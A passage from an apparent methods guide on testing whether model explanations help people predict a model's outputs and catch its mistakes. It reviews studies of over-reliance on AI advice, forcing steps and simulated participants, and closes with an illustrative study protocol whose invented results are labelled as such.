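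This suggests the analysts may not have missed much, and that making them read more carefully wouldn't have helped. But the comparison is rough. The stand-ins predicted individual analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's score did, and they had only 1,000 transactions to learn from, so they may have missed something an expert would see.

People do use extra information when they can see a model's scores, if the information suits the task. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe an experiment in which participants had to find the article that matched a summary, a simplified version of how conference organisers match submitted papers to reviewers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made participants more confident but less accurate than the model's scores alone. The researchers then highlighted passages that were similar in the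 summary and the article, whether or not the model had relied on them, and participants did better than with the scores alone. Those highlights would help little in a simulation task, because they don't explain the model.

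## Designs that use both tasks

A study can hide the model's prediction for part of each trial, or run a simulation task and a decision task one after the other. Both designs let researchers direct participants' attention to the explanation while keeping the realistic decision. But answering one question can change how people answer the next.

### Guessing the model's prediction before seeing it

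*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used both tasks in each trial. Participants saw facts about a New York apartment and guessed what price a model would predict. Then they saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

The model was a formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added the results. Some participants could see the formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight. All four versions made the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

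Each trial gives two scores:

- simulation error = the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess of it
- deviation = the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the price

On ordinary apartments, a small deviation was good, because the model was more accurate than the participants. But the test ended with two odd apartments, one of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced these far too high, so a large deviation there meant the participant had corrected a mistake.

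Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments and changed the steps between them:

| Experiment | People | Steps before the final estimate | Did people correct mistakes less when they could see the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, then see it | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices typical of the whole US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate all the prices before hearing of the model, then see its predictions | No clear difference |
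| 4 | 800 | See the model's prediction without guessing it | Yes, unless a message warned that the apartment was unusual |

In the two experiments with a simulation step, people who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. People who could see a formula also corrected less of the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment than people who could not. A researcher who ran only the simulation task would have recommended showing people the two-feature formula and would have missed the other two results.

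People corrected the model's mistakes less well when they could see its formula, and the number of features seemed to make little difference. Their ability to simulate the model doesn't explain this over-trust, because the visible eight-feature formula was the hardest of the four versions to simulate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that all the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, which fits the effect of the warning in the fourth experiment.

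The guess may also have affected the final estimate, because in the first two experiments it stayed on screen while participants gave their own price. Someone who simulated the formula well had just entered a price that was far too high, and may have stayed close to it. People who couldn't see the formula tended to assume the model would allow for the odd layout, so they had a lower number in front of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed. Still, the possible effect is a good reason not to put a simulation question just before a decision that is supposed to be realistic.

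Asking for people's own answer first can go wrong too. The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. In a pilot study, participants gave their first estimate of each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who could see the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the predictions they hadn't yet seen, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. Because these estimates were no longer independent of the model, the researchers decided to collect all the first estimates before mentioning the model.

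### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether steps of this kind reduce over-trust. They call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt people who would otherwise accept a suggestion without much thought. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its errors came from failing to recognise that ingredient in the picture.

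In two designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The other three were forcing designs. In one, participants answered first and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
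| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trusted the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing improved people's choice of ingredient by 0.66 standard deviations when the AI was wrong, and reduced over-trust by 0.36. Both differences are statistically significant, but people in the forcing conditions still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

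Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and by a rough calculation people accepted about 72% of the right suggestions when they saw them immediately and 67% in the forcing designs. That gives a d′ of about 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and more reluctant to accept either.

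It is less certain that the forcing designs lower user ratings. The paper reports that people liked the most effective designs least, but of the ratings in the table, only complexity differed significantly between the forcing designs and the others. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. Participants who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but that could simply mean that trusting people accept more of the AI's mistakes, whichever design they see.

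The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that answering first is what helped. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested that step separately in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, where 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Answering first made no real difference. People who guessed before seeing the model's prediction and then guessed again were wrong by 8.5 years on average, compared with 8.4 years for people who saw the prediction at once and 10.0 years for people with no help.

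More recent results also vary. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people solved brain teasers, and those who had to try alone before using ChatGPT did better than those who could use it from the start. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Researchers can also leave the AI's prediction on the screen and check that people have read the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to select the features mentioned in the explanation before giving their final answer.

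All of these steps change the behaviour the researcher is trying to measure. If a fraud tool will show analysts its score at once, but the study makes them answer first, over-trust may look lower in the study than it will be at work. If the finished tool will include one of these steps, the study should include it too.

### Screening explanations before testing them on people

Researchers can also use the two tasks at different stages, first screening many explanations with an inexpensive test and then trying the most promising ones with people making realistic decisions.

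Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose screening explanations by training a separate small machine learning model, or agent, with each kind, so that researchers can drop the kinds that don't help the agent. These agents are much like the ones Martin and colleagues trained on what the fraud analysts had seen.

The study compared how agents and people answered a question about a furniture-pricing model: would the predicted price rise if the item were longer? Each row has 20 human participants, and the agents had trained on 1,000 examples. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

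| Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

Only LIME clearly helped, and it helped both agents and people. When the task was to detect an error in a model's training data, SHAP and GAM helped both, and LIME helped people little if at all. The agents' results therefore showed which explanations were useful in each task. They didn't predict how well people would do, and the small differences between the other conditions didn't carry over to people.

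Chen, Johnson and colleagues also report that their agents reproduced Hase and Bansal's result that LIME helps with forward simulation. This evidence is weaker because the agents saw an explanation of the item they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had withheld from people, and because the LIME explanation included its own estimate of the output. After 16 training examples, agents with the full LIME explanation were right 94.2% of the time, compared with 86.3% for agents given only the word or feature weights and 82.3% for agents with no explanation. Much of LIME's apparent advantage may therefore have come from label leakage.

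Nofshin and colleagues used simulated users to predict which properties of an explanation would help with which task. The simulations predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven held among all the human participants and 13 among the better-scoring half of each group, and none was significant in the opposite direction. Each group had only about ten people, so some real differences probably went undetected. However, the researchers had favoured test questions on which the simulated users showed the predicted effect, which made agreement more likely.

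Neither method is very informative about over-trust, because an agent isn't inclined to copy a label to save effort, and Nofshin and colleagues didn't test for it.

Language models might imitate such behaviour better. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 models take the place of people in versions of five published studies. They then compared how the models and the original participants ranked the conditions in each study. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, averaged 0.65 overall and 0.67 for a study of reliance on AI advice.

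The second figure is less impressive than it seems because that study had only three conditions. Half of all possible orders of three conditions correlate positively with the human order, and swapping two neighbouring conditions still gives a correlation of 0.5. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5, and only four reproduced the human order.

Kenny and colleagues also left a second reliance task, classifying biographies, out of their main results because the language models did so well without advice that advice could hardly help them. Film reviews would probably pose the same problem. In a different setting, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o couldn't accurately imitate the behaviour of 30 people.

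Screening is therefore better at rejecting explanations than at approving them. Even a rejection can be a mistake if people have relevant knowledge that the stand-in lacks, as a doctor reading a scan would. Kenny and colleagues suggest testing the shortlisted methods on people. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models in simulation tasks, likewise presents its results as a reason to run human studies, not a replacement for them.

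### An example protocol for the film-review classifier

The following protocol is an illustration with invented results. It tests whether highlighting the words with the largest LIME weights helps people understand Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier and catch its mistakes.

1. **Choose the reviews.** The researcher picks 40 reviews for a decision task and another 40 for a simulation task. The classifier is right on half of each set, and each half contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.
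2. **Assign the groups.** Chance decides whether a participant gets no aid, the predicted label only, the explanation only, or both.
3. **Run the decision task.** Participants read the first 40 reviews with whatever aid their group gets, and say whether each is positive or negative. They get no feedback.
4. **Run the simulation task.** Everyone studies 16 more reviews with the classifier's outputs. The two groups with explanations also see the highlights. Everyone then predicts the classifier's output for the other 40 reviews, without any aid.

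The decision task comes first so that guessing the classifier's outputs can't influence the decisions. But by the second task, the "label only" and "both" groups have already seen 40 predicted labels. The researcher should therefore compare "both" with "label only", and "explanation only" with "no aid", because the groups in each pair have seen the same outputs.

As in Lai and Tan's study, the highlights don't show which label a word supports. The results therefore apply only to highlights of this kind, and a product that shows signed weights would need its own test.

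Chu and colleagues included the same four groups in their study of age estimation. Participants' average error was 10.0 years with no aid, 9.7 with only a heatmap, 8.4 with only the prediction and 8.0 with both. Neither improvement from adding the heatmap was statistically significant. The study had no simulation task, so it is unclear whether people learned anything about the model from the heatmaps.

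Since a review can only be positive or negative, an answer that matches the predicted label counts as accepting it, even if the participant couldn't see it. The main scores are:

- the share of right labels accepted (a), the share of wrong labels accepted (b), and d′ for each group
- pull of the label = b with the label only − b with no aid
- over-trust added by the explanation = b with both − b with the label only
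- simulation gain = simulation accuracy with both − simulation accuracy with the label only

Suppose the results look like this:

| Group | Right labels accepted (a) | Wrong labels accepted (b) | d′ | Decision accuracy in the test | Decision accuracy at the classifier's usual error rate | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | 75% | 84% | 60% |
| Explanation only | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | 75% | 84% | 68% |
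| Label only | 95% | 55% | 1.5 | 70% | 85% | 62% |
| Both | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 66% | 85% | 72% |

The explanation improves performance in the simulation task by 10 points. In the decision task, the label increases over-trust by 15 points and the explanation adds another 10. The remaining 40% comes from people misreading some of the same difficult reviews as the classifier. It can't come from copying, because people with no aid never saw the labels.

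Since d′ stays the same, the label and the explanation have only made people more willing to accept the classifier's answers. The classifier labels about 81% of ordinary reviews correctly, and accuracy on ordinary reviews would be 85% with or without the explanation. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would therefore conclude that the explanation was harmless.

People may predict the classifier's labels well but fail to catch its errors for two reasons. They may stop reading the highlights once a label is on the screen, or they may read them but be unable to tell whether the label is right from knowing which words influenced it. To find out which, the researcher could add a group that sees both the label and the highlights and must select the highlighted words before answering, as in *More Isn't Always Better*. If d′ is higher in that group, inattention was probably at least part of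 the problem. If it isn't, making people read the highlights is unlikely to help.

Other results would call for different conclusions:

| Simulation gain | Explanation's effect on decisions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | d′ rises | People learned how the classifier behaves, and the explanation also helped them catch mistakes |
| No | d′ rises | The explanation helps people check a label without teaching them to predict the next one |
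| No | a and b rise, d′ doesn't | The explanation is persuasive but not informative |
| No | No change | The explanation contains little of use, or people couldn't use what it contains |

In the last case, a trained agent could help decide between the two possibilities. If the agent can't use the highlights either, they probably contain little of use.

A test set in which half the labels are wrong may also make people warier than they would be at work. The researcher can recalculate accuracy for the usual error rate, as in the table of invented results, but can't calculate how people would have behaved if mistakes had been rarer. If an explanation does well, the researcher should therefore test it in a second decision task with the usual share of mistakes, preferably with the people who will use the system.

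The study also has to be large enough for "no change" to mean something. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the share of wrong labels each person accepts has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 64 people per group, or 256 across the four groups. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,000 people in total, and that tests only one kind of explanation.
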